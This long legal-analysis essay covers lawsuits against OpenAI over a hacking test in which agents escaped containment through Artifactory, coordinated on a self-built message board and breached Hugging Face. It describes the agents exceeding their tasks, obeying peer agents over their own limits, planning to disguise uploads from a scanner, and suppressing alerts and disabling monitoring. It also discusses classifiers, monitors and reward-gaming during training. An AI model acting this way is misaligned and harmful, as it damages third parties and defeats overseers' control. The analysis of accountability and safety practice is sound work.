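These records should still exist. By late August, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents and Alabama had issued a subpoena, according to The Next Web. But California's attorney general says OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. That material doesn't include staff's messages to each other, which are the most likely to show what they believed on July 7.

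## Whether the missing safeguards caused the breach

Whether the missing safeguards made any difference is a separate question from what OpenAI's staff knew. If the agents would have broken into Hugging Face with every filter running, switching the filters off did no harm, even if it was careless. LASST can mostly avoid this issue in its hacking claim, because CDAFA covers anyone who knowingly causes unauthorized access, and the access wouldn't have happened without OpenAI's test. But LASST also accuses OpenAI of making others bear the harms of its "unsafe decision-making", and that accusation is much weaker if switching off the filters changed nothing. AB 316 still allows OpenAI to present evidence that the missing safeguards didn't cause the breach.

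### Two tests for causation

A court usually begins by asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular act or omission. If it wouldn't have, that act or omission is a but-for cause. Suppose someone leaves a garden gate open and the dog gets out. Leaving the gate open is a but-for cause if the gate was the only way out, but not if the dog would otherwise have left through a hole in the fence.

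The but-for test works poorly when either of two causes would have been enough. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither counts as a cause under the test, because the house would have burned anyway. California courts instead ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, a test the state's Supreme Court endorsed in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). Under the state's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause.

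Outside unusual cases like the two fires, conduct still isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. LASST would therefore have to show that a missing safeguard, had it been in place, would more likely than not have changed the outcome. Whether it can show this depends on the safeguard.

### What the experiments found

The classifiers would almost certainly have prevented the breach, though mainly by stopping the test from running. OpenAI says it found that they would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym outputs, but it gives no numbers and doesn't describe its evaluations. The *ExploitGym* paper, which predates the breach, provides better evidence. It reports that OpenAI's default filters, when switched back on for GPT-5.5, stopped the model in 88.2% of cases before it had used any tools. In the rest, the model got through an average of 4.4 requests and made no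 progress towards an attack.

An agent stopped that early would have had little chance to find a way out through Artifactory. GPT-5.5 is older and probably less persistent than the model that did most of the hacking, so the filters might have done somewhat worse in July. METR didn't test this, but thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

OpenAI has published no comparable experiment on refusals, although it admits to reducing them. The ExploitGym results suggest that ordinary refusals wouldn't have stopped many agents from starting. With the filters off but its training unchanged, GPT-5.4 refused on safety grounds only 36 times in a test of 898 tasks. A model might still be more likely to refuse when the target is a real company, but nobody has published a test of that.

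After the breach, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It compared the light, generic prompts it gives research models with the production system prompt and harness of its coding agent, Codex. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) With the Codex setup, models' tendency to compromise such infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of the baseline.

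OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and its wording, "can drop", suggests this may be the best result rather than the average. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, gives the drop as "over 100x" but attributes it to the ChatGPT setup instead of Codex. The technical report contains both versions. Neither document gives the number of runs, the baseline rate or the model tested. The tested model probably wasn't the internal research model, which OpenAI had stopped running by July 25. The experiment changed the prompt and the harness together, so it doesn't show which mattered.

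Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and only a few had to find a way out before others could follow. If 10 agents would have found a route independently under the generic prompt, dividing each agent's chance by 100 reduces the expected number to 0.1. Assuming the agents act independently, the chance that at least one gets out is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. If 300 agents would have found a route, the expected number is 3 and the chance of at least one escape is about 95%. The attack might still have failed in that case, since a handful of agents couldn't have done nearly as much work together as the 700 or so that took part.

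OpenAI tested auto-review by running the reviewing model on records of individual agents' runs from the real attack. It found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This test was closer to what happened in July than the prompt experiment was. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how many runs it tested, how it chose them or how many harmless actions the model also flagged. It also isn't clear whether the model saw every action or, as in Codex, only those that need elevated permissions.

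A replay also can't show how an agent would have reacted to being blocked. METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. When a Hugging Face scanner rejected one agent's upload, for example, the agent planned to disguise what the scanner had caught. Live review would probably have slowed the agents a lot, but a reviewer that catches "most" dangerous actions could still miss one that allows a breach.

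Monitoring the agents' reasoning would have helped only if people had acted on the alerts. OpenAI writes that its current system would have paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". If OpenAI is counting back from the first leak of Hugging Face's data early on July 11, the page would have come before an agent found the 14 credentials on July 10. But that system includes changes OpenAI made after studying the breach, so the July version might have done worse. Responders had also let a run continue after the June 27 alert. Under rules OpenAI has since adopted, they would be expected to pause a run if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

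### Why the results help both sides

In the heading above the experiments, OpenAI says its production guardrails "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". This reassures customers that the products they use are safer than the agents in the test, but for LASST it is close to an admission that leaving the guardrails out mattered. If the Codex setup makes a model a hundred times less likely to attack other systems, running without it made the model a hundred times more likely to do so, at least by OpenAI's own measure.

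OpenAI would find it awkward to dispute these results in court, because doing so would undermine what it tells customers. The rule against using later precautions as evidence of negligence probably wouldn't exclude the experiments, since testing a safeguard after an accident isn't a precaution.

OpenAI's evidence could be biased in either direction. The company benefits commercially if its safeguards look effective, but in this lawsuit it would benefit if they looked irrelevant. It published the results a month before LASST sued, when the commercial motive was probably stronger. The figures may therefore exaggerate how well the safeguards work, and so make LASST's case on causation look stronger than it is. No outside group has repeated the experiments.

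OpenAI's better reply is to accept the results but argue that they rest on the wrong comparison. The classifiers would have stopped the breach more or less by preventing the test itself. In a negligence claim, a court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care, not every possible precaution. So it also matters what else went wrong, and whether OpenAI could have run a safer test that still produced a useful measurement.

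### Containment and training as causes

Something besides the missing filters must have contributed to the July breach. *ExploitGym*'s main experiments were run with the developers' filters off, and the paper's main text describes no agent getting out of the test environment. The comparison is rough because those models were older and usually had only two hours per task.

The containment failure is the clearest candidate for a cause of the breach. The agents had no known way out except through the flaws in Artifactory, which makes those flaws a but-for cause.

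Shared credentials contributed less directly. OpenAI had removed the agents' shared Artifactory login before the July runs, but the agents built a new message board without it. The login may have contributed earlier, because it made the first board possible while the internal research model was still in training.

Training also affected what agents did when they got stuck. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of its environment, changed the time and was rewarded. In another, an agent that had to recreate a hidden software library got access to the original, copied it and was also rewarded. Such probing increased during training. OpenAI also found that serious forms of unauthorized communication between agents, such as sharing data, rose sharply, although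 the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant.

Agents then began taking instructions from each other on the message board. In an example from OpenAI's blog post, an agent paused because it thought it shouldn't harm real infrastructure outside its task. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and carried on. OpenAI thinks agents learned to use improvised channels because it had trained them to collaborate through an official one.

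This is good evidence of bad habits but weaker evidence that they caused the breach. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed", and it hasn't reported training a similar model without them for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found by searching for traces of the main board, so the research model's particular training wasn't needed to join in. That training may have been needed to start the board, since agents running on the research model started it.

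These causes compete with the guardrail allegation, but they shift little responsibility away from OpenAI, which chose the containment, ran the training and decided how long the agents could work. Some causes were outside OpenAI's control, including flaws in JFrog's and Hugging Face's software and credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public. But several causes can each be a substantial factor, so OpenAI can't escape liability just by showing that someone else's mistake also contributed.

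### The unsolvable tasks

OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 would be expected to make up only about 22% if being unsolved had no bearing on which tasks were discussed.

If the 93% is a share of distinct tasks, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved. They can have discussed at most about 213 tasks, since only 198 were unsolved and 198 is 93% of 213. That leaves no more than about 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

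Other evidence suggests why. METR quotes an agent that recognized it was going beyond its task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The *ExploitGym* paper had described a milder version of this behavior in May. In a few cases, agents decided the assigned flaw couldn't be exploited and began looking for others.

However, agents used the board partly to ask for help, and an agent that has solved its task has little reason to ask. Agents with solvable tasks could also stop once they finished, while the others kept running. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. The unsolved tasks may therefore have contributed mainly by keeping agents working long enough to find the board. They would still be a cause, but a shorter time limit might have worked as well as removing those tasks.

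The 93% also describes what agents discussed, not which agents attacked Hugging Face. Once the attack began, more than 90% of the established participants joined, so an agent's own task may not have mattered much by then. OpenAI hasn't reported rerunning the test without the 198 tasks. If a few agents with difficult but solvable tasks had started a board anyway, the attack might have happened the same way.

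Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. But METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, are impossible to solve as intended. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check whether an agent had used the assigned flaw, so an agent could "solve" an impossible task by finding another way in. In the ExploitGym paper, for example, GPT-5.5 obtained the secret code that proves a successful attack on 210 tasks, but used the assigned flaw on only 120 of them.

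### Whether a safer test would still have worked

OpenAI is right that its blocking classifiers would have made the test pointless. But it could have made the test safer in other ways, some of which would have affected the measurement very little.

| Change to the test | Likely effect on the breach | Likely effect on the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on blocking classifiers | Prevents it | Ruins it |
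| Forbid attacks on anything except the assigned target | Far fewer attempts, but perhaps not none | Probably small, but unpublished |
| Monitor agents' reasoning live and stop bad runs | Prevents it if staff act on the alerts | Almost none |
| Cut every link to the internet and shared services | Closes the route that agents used | Small, if agents get the packages they need in advance |
| Shorten the runs | Fewer agents find the message board | Understates what the strongest models can do |
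| Let agents report that a task is impossible | Less reason to look for a way out | Agents may give up on hard but solvable tasks |

The instruction to use only the assigned flaw did not restrain the agents. The Codex result suggests that a system prompt explicitly forbidding attacks on other systems might have worked better. OpenAI could check whether such a ban spoils the measurement by comparing agents' scores with and without it on tasks its models can already solve. It has published the drop in attacks on other infrastructure but not the effect on ExploitGym scores. Without those scores, it is hard to tell whether the Codex setup made the agents respect limits or just made them less willing to hack anything.

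Shorter runs would have been a worse compromise because they would have hidden the kind of ability that OpenAI wanted to measure. When *ExploitGym* extended the time limit from two hours to six, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks without leveling off. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped improving within 30 minutes.

Live monitoring would have interfered least, although a crude monitor would page staff constantly during a hacking test. Disconnection would have been more dependable, since it doesn't rely on anyone responding in time. OpenAI could have given each agent its own offline copy of the packages it was likely to need, though the lack of unusual tools might have lowered some scores slightly. After the breach, OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes, so at least some of its research could evidently continue without it. ExploitGym remained disabled,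 however, so this doesn't prove that the test would have run smoothly.

Separating the agents from one another but leaving them a path to the internet would have been less reliable. According to METR, the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials was also the first to make the company's servers disclose private data. It had probably looked for the credentials at another agent's request, but it made much of this progress alone.

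The outside connection also undermined the measurement OpenAI was trying to protect, because agents could get answers without doing the tasks and pooled work that each was supposed to do alone. A high score from such a run is weak evidence of what one agent can do, so a disconnected test would probably have given OpenAI more reliable results.

LASST may therefore have a stronger argument about offline packages and monitoring than about classifiers, which OpenAI had the best reason to turn off. Offline packages would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, and monitoring might have given staff a day's warning, without making the test pointless. The press coverage doesn't show whether LASST makes this argument in the complaint.

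## Negligence, unfair practice and public nuisance

LASST does not appear to accuse OpenAI of negligence, although the published evidence fits carelessness better than knowledge. Lotz, Constantin and Bot Mutiny all describe a case brought under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), and none mentions a negligence claim. LASST also isn't asking for damages, the usual remedy for negligence.

Other plaintiffs have brought a wider range of claims. In June, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT on ten counts, including negligence and gross negligence, according to the National Law Review (2026). On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction in that case to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

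Intentionally weakening guardrails can still be negligent, because a deliberate choice can be careless about its consequences. Suppose a contractor takes down a stair railing to carry in a piano, doesn't block off the stairs, and somebody falls. The contractor had a good reason to remove the railing and didn't mean anyone to fall, but a court would still ask whether a careful contractor would have left the stairs open. Similarly, OpenAI could be negligent even if it had a sound reason for switching off the classifiers and nobody there knew its agents were inside Hugging Face.

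### Duty, breach and damage

A plaintiff suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused it damage. Causation varies by safeguard, but the other elements can be applied to the July test as a whole.

Duty is probably the easiest element to establish. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people and companies responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Courts make policy exceptions for whole categories of conduct, based on factors such as how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy a burden the duty would impose. A judge would therefore ask something like whether developers who test hacking agents should take care to keep them out of other people's computers, and the answer is very likely yes. OpenAI built and ran these agents itself, so it probably couldn't rely on California's usual rule that no one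 has to protect strangers from a third party.

OpenAI might say that nobody could have foreseen such an attack. Mishcon de Reya wrote that the next organization in this position may find that argument harder to make, given the attention the Hugging Face attack received, which implies that OpenAI could make it with some credibility. But the firm wrote this on July 23, a month before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached the internet in May and taken over Artifactory in June. Those earlier incidents gave OpenAI warning, which put it in roughly the position that Mishcon de Reya expected the next organization to be in.

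Whether OpenAI breached its duty depends on which of its choices the plaintiff challenges. Running a hacking test without classifiers is defensible, because the classifiers would have ruined the measurement. It is harder to defend restarting the test two days after finding that agents had taken over their only link to outside software, with that link still in place and nobody monitoring their reasoning. A plaintiff would do better to argue that OpenAI removed one protection without making sure the others were adequate.

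Hugging Face could show damage more easily than anyone else. Agents took its private code and data, and it had to investigate the intrusion and replace credentials. *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen, says the incident also affected a customer account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. The published accounts give no dollar figure for these losses.

Even so, Hugging Face might have trouble recovering its costs in negligence. California generally doesn't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury to the plaintiff or damage to its property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from an underground gas storage facility drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles neighborhood for months, and local businesses sued for lost income. The state's Supreme Court ruled against them,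 largely because it saw no workable way to decide which of the many businesses that lost money could sue.

Hugging Face has a stronger case than those businesses because the agents interfered with its own servers. But OpenAI could argue that the agents damaged nothing physical, and that investigators' fees and staff overtime are purely financial losses. In a 2003 insurance dispute, a California appeals court held that a company that lost its stored data had suffered no physical loss. The court was interpreting an insurance policy, so its decision is only a rough guide to negligence law.

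CDAFA, the anti-hacking law, addresses this problem by letting the owner of a computer recover what it reasonably spent checking whether an intruder had altered anything. But it requires proof of knowledge, so Hugging Face could also plead a claim that doesn't depend on what OpenAI knew, though that claim would cover its costs less clearly.

LASST does not have that choice, because a negligence claim would almost certainly fail. Its loss, the staff time spent on briefings, is purely financial and further removed from the break-in than the shops' losses were from the gas leak. The UCL requires only that LASST lost money or property as a result of the practice, which is a good reason to sue under it.

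In a negligence case brought by Hugging Face, OpenAI's deliberate choice would matter most to punitive damages. California allows these when the plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". If the defendant is a company, someone senior enough to set policy must have shown that disregard or approved it. Proof that an executive had read the June findings and restarted the test anyway might therefore be enough, while proof only that staff knowingly left the classifiers off would not.

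### Weighing a precaution against its cost

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York proposed a test for negligence. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker and sunk with its cargo. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and wasn't there to raise the alarm. To decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault, Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under his test, an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

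California judges don't ask jurors to do this multiplication, but jurors may weigh similar factors. The figures in the table are invented, and assume that a break-in would cost other people $20 million and has a 10% chance of happening if the test isn't changed.

| | Turn on the classifiers | Cut every network path |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break-in afterwards | About 0% | 1%, since staff can misconfigure a network |
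| Expected loss avoided | 10% × $20 million = $2 million | 9% × $20 million = $1.8 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $10 million, because the test becomes worthless | $300,000, for offline packages and slightly lower scores |
| Negligent to skip it? | No | Yes |

The two precautions prevent nearly the same loss, but one costs more than thirty times as much as the other. That difference matters more than the particular figures. If a break-in could cost $1 billion instead of $20 million, the classifiers would look worthwhile on their own, because they would prevent an expected loss of $100 million. But a developer that had already cut the network paths would face only a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Also turning on the classifiers would reduce the expected loss by $10 million, which is exactly what they cost.

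The warnings affect P, the probability of a break-in. Suppose that in April a careful engineer would have estimated it at 1%. If offline packages remove nine-tenths of the risk, they save an expected $180,000 and cost $300,000, so OpenAI could reasonably have done without them. At 10%, the expected saving is six times the cost. The break-even point is a little under 2%. Running the same test without offline packages could therefore have been reasonable in April and negligent in July, even if nobody at OpenAI was close to certain that agents would escape again.

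A real case would be much less clear. Nobody had measured the chance of a break-in, and the worst outcomes, such as an attack on a hospital, matter most but are the hardest to estimate. OpenAI would also argue that its tests benefit the public, because developers and governments need to know what these models can do. That argument strengthens OpenAI's case on classifiers, because giving up the test would mean losing that benefit. It makes little difference to the case on offline packages, because using them would preserve most of the benefit.

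### Whether common practice is a defense

OpenAI could also argue that other careful organizations test models in the same way. One good example is a test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began on July 25, which OpenAI (2026) described in a post published on August 4. The institute had disabled the cyber classifiers to measure underlying capability, which was also OpenAI's reason in the ExploitGym runs. It also gave the agents live internet access so that they could find tools as a human attacker would.

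That test went wrong too. The institute had told the agents which simulated networks to attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it hadn't specified how they could use the internet. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which, among other things, reused a login token that another lab's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. The other 17 involved models from another lab.

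In the same post, OpenAI reported an incident at Irregular, a security company that tests its models. Irregular told the models that its test was offline, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. The test's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, which a model then broke into.

These examples are strong evidence that testing without classifiers was normal. The *ExploitGym* paper also supports this, because its main experiments ran without the developers' filters. The institute's containment was less strict than OpenAI's in one respect, since OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet altogether. But the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI's agents reached the public internet on July 8, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them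 came on July 19. The institute also began its test four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the test is only indirect evidence of what careful testers were doing before the disclosure.

In any case, common practice is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Working radio receivers would have given the crews a storm warning in time to shelter, but few tug owners had installed them. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. California's standard jury instructions likewise let jurors consider what others in the field do but don't make that decisive.

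Hand's reasoning is weak against the custom of turning off classifiers, which has a good technical reason. It applies better to containment, because people who study malware have long kept dangerous software on disconnected machines. That precaution was already available, as radios were in 1928 when the barges sank. OpenAI could reply that *ExploitGym*'s own rules permit package downloads, so allowing them was also customary. But it would need to show a much more specific custom of resuming such a test within days of agents taking over the download service, and no published source describes one.

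### Why later improvements may not count

OpenAI has since taken Artifactory out of its research sandboxes and told responders to pause a suspicious run if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars using later precautions like these to prove negligence, though most people would see them as good evidence that OpenAI could have done the same in June.

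The rule covers only precautions taken after the event. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on July 5 and 6, after the June takeover but before agents entered Hugging Face, so a plaintiff suing over the July break-in could use that repair to show what OpenAI already understood. A plaintiff may also use later changes for other purposes. For example, if OpenAI's witnesses testified that hacking tests can't run without Artifactory, the plaintiff could point out that OpenAI has since removed it.

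OpenAI may want to bring up the improvements itself, because LASST and the state are both seeking orders about future conduct, and a judge is less likely to grant one if the danger has passed. Boone reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, replying to the state, listed strengthened safeguards and a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. If OpenAI relies on these changes, it will struggle to stop its opponents from asking why it made them only after the break-in.

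### The "unfair" prong of the UCL

LASST's unfairness claim is the part of its case closest to negligence. If LASST can't prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the access, it could still argue that the way OpenAI ran the test was an unfair business practice. But California has no settled definition of "unfair".

In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the state's Supreme Court said that judges shouldn't simply apply their own ideas of fairness, and it set a strict test for disputes between competitors. It didn't set a test for consumer cases. Appeals courts have since used at least three different tests in those cases, and in 2020 the Supreme Court noted the disagreement without resolving it. LASST is neither OpenAI's competitor nor, in this case, its customer, so it isn't clear which test a judge would use.

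| Test | What the judge asks | How it might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Does the harm outweigh the usefulness of the practice? | Best for LASST, since offline packages would have kept most of the usefulness |
| Tethering | Does the practice offend a policy found in a specific law? | LASST can cite CDAFA's aim of protecting computers; OpenAI can answer that CDAFA punishes only knowing access |
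| Federal Trade Commission | Did consumers suffer substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs? | Hardest for LASST, because the main victim was a company and any injury to consumers is less clear |

LASST argues that it is fundamentally unfair for OpenAI to be "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making," in the words Lotz quotes. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. In the invented figures, cutting the network paths costs OpenAI $300,000 and saves everyone together $1.8 million. But if OpenAI expects to pay only a tenth of any loss, because victims don't sue or can't recover damages, it saves itself only $180,000. A company considering only its own finances would therefore skip the precaution, even though the total savings exceed the cost.

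This is a good argument for making AI developers pay for the damage they do. It less clearly describes an unfair practice, because almost every business puts some risk on outsiders. A delivery company does so by driving its vans, and people wouldn't normally call that unfair unless the company neglected the brakes. LASST therefore has to show that OpenAI imposed an unreasonable risk, which again requires the comparison in *Carroll Towing*, and identify safeguards whose absence made a difference.

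OpenAI could cite *Klein v. Earth Elements* (1997), in which a pet food maker had unknowingly sold contaminated food. A California appeals court held that unintentionally distributing a defective product wasn't an unfair practice under the UCL. OpenAI would say that it likewise let its agents out by accident. LASST could reply that the pet food maker hadn't chosen to remove anything or kept selling after a warning, whereas OpenAI deliberately left its classifiers off and restarted the test after agents had taken over Artifactory. The word "intentionally" helps LASST more here than under CDAFA, because a judge deciding what is fair can consider a deliberate choice even if nobody knew where it would lead.

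OpenAI would probably add that the legislature limited CDAFA to people who act knowingly, and that LASST shouldn't be able to avoid that limit by calling the same conduct unfair. *Cel-Tech* partly answers this argument, because it protects conduct from a UCL claim only if a law actually permits it, not if the law merely fails to prohibit it. No California statute permits a company to carelessly let hacking agents escape. But a judge may still be reluctant to use a word as vague as "unfair" to fill a gap in a detailed statute.

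### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the UCL and for public nuisance. He avoids LASST's problem with knowing access because the nuisance claim doesn't require proof that OpenAI violated CDAFA. As the state's representative, he also doesn't have to show that he lost money. The BBC thought this was the first suit by a US state over the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

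The California Attorney General alleges near the start of the complaint that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" when it experiments with models and trains them. "Omits or removes" covers both GPT-5.6 Sol, which lost protections it had for customers, and the internal research model, which may never have had them. The phrase "decision to disable", Lotz's paraphrase of LASST, clearly fits only GPT-5.6 Sol.

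The complaint also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability is a negligence concept, although the caption cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute. "Entirely" is probably too strong. After June, OpenAI could foresee that agents might get out again and misuse outside systems, but it could hardly foresee that some 700 of them would cooperate in an attack on Hugging Face. Courts usually ask only whether the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, so Bonta doesn't need to prove that the attack was entirely foreseeable.

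Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deception, which LASST doesn't appear to do. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight". If OpenAI said that without qualification, the lack of monitoring is a serious problem for it. The lack of classifiers is a smaller problem, because *ExploitGym*, a paper co-written by OpenAI employees, had described testing without filters two months before the breach.

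### Public nuisance and what OpenAI must have known

A public nuisance is a condition, such as a polluted river or a blocked road, that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, so a judge again has to weigh harm against usefulness. Courts have also long treated some dangers, such as explosives stored near homes, as nuisances before they cause any harm. Bonta's theory is similar, since Boone reports his claim that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.

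The leading California decision on what a defendant must have known is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), about companies that had promoted lead paint for the inside of homes decades earlier. The appeals court required proof that the companies actually knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint, not just that they should have known. The state could prove this with circumstantial evidence, and didn't have to show that the companies knew which houses or children the paint would harm.

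This is much easier to prove than what LASST has to prove under CDAFA. Bonta needs evidence that OpenAI knew its testing was hazardous, whereas LASST needs evidence that someone knew about unauthorized access, or was willfully blind to it. By July 5, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over a service connected to the internet. A court could reasonably conclude that they knew of a hazard, although OpenAI would answer that it believed rebuilding the service had removed the hazard.

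Bonta may not need to meet that standard. The paint companies had promoted a product that other people put on walls, and the court required proof of knowledge before holding them liable. OpenAI, however, ran the test itself, and California courts have sometimes held defendants liable for nuisances they created directly through negligence. Bonta could argue that the hack was such a nuisance.

OpenAI admitted to the state that there had been more than 80 losses of control, which is useful evidence of a continuing hazard that the court could abate. How useful it is depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, a term that neither the complaint's opening pages nor Bot Mutiny's account defines. An agent reading a forbidden web page and a group of agents taking over a company's servers might each count as one. Boone adds that Bonta cites OpenAI's early October report that agents inside the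 company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they could, switching on the monitoring that was missing in July may not be a complete remedy.

OpenAI's strongest objection may be that nuisance law is the wrong tool. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids in 2021, partly because it thought judges shouldn't use nuisance law to regulate whole industries. California is more receptive because of *ConAgra*, in which the court treated housing as an essential community resource, like water or electricity, and so accepted that lead paint in private homes could harm the public. Bonta could make a similar argument about internet-connected computers.

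Bonta is seeking much broader remedies than LASST. He wants an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, civil penalties and, according to Boone, any profits from the risky practices. The UCL caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts violations. Counting each of the roughly 700 attacking agents once would give at most $1.75 million, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting misleading statements could give far more. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh. The trial judge in that case had counted individual marketing communications as violations.

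### OpenAI's claim that the state singled it out

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has said publicly that the suit seems to "single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major lab has identified. This is partly true. The UK institute traced most of the events in its test to another lab's models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, in a suit it brought with three other nonprofits against five AI developers, cites a false report that one of Anthropic's models submitted to the Philadelphia police. California has sued only OpenAI over incidents of this kind.

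It is a weak legal defense. Similar conduct by other companies doesn't excuse OpenAI's, and a company that complains of selective enforcement generally has to show that officials chose it for an improper reason. Bonta had an obvious proper reason, since OpenAI's agents carried out the largest publicly documented attack. The nonprofits' suit also shows that OpenAI is not the only target of such claims. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) covered it as a case against the industry.

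The complaint about fairness is a stronger objection to the remedy. If a court made only OpenAI test offline and under constant monitoring, its competitors could go on testing more cheaply, and the public would still face the same risk from them. Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI wants to work with Bonta's office on "practical safety standards for the entire industry". A legislature could impose such standards, but a judge in this case can bind only OpenAI.

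The reply could also hurt OpenAI in court. Under *ConAgra*, the state must show that OpenAI knew of the hazard, and Bonta could cite OpenAI's own statement that every major lab has identified the challenge. But the statement doesn't show when OpenAI recognized the problem, so he would still need documents from before July to prove that the company knew about it when it restarted the test.
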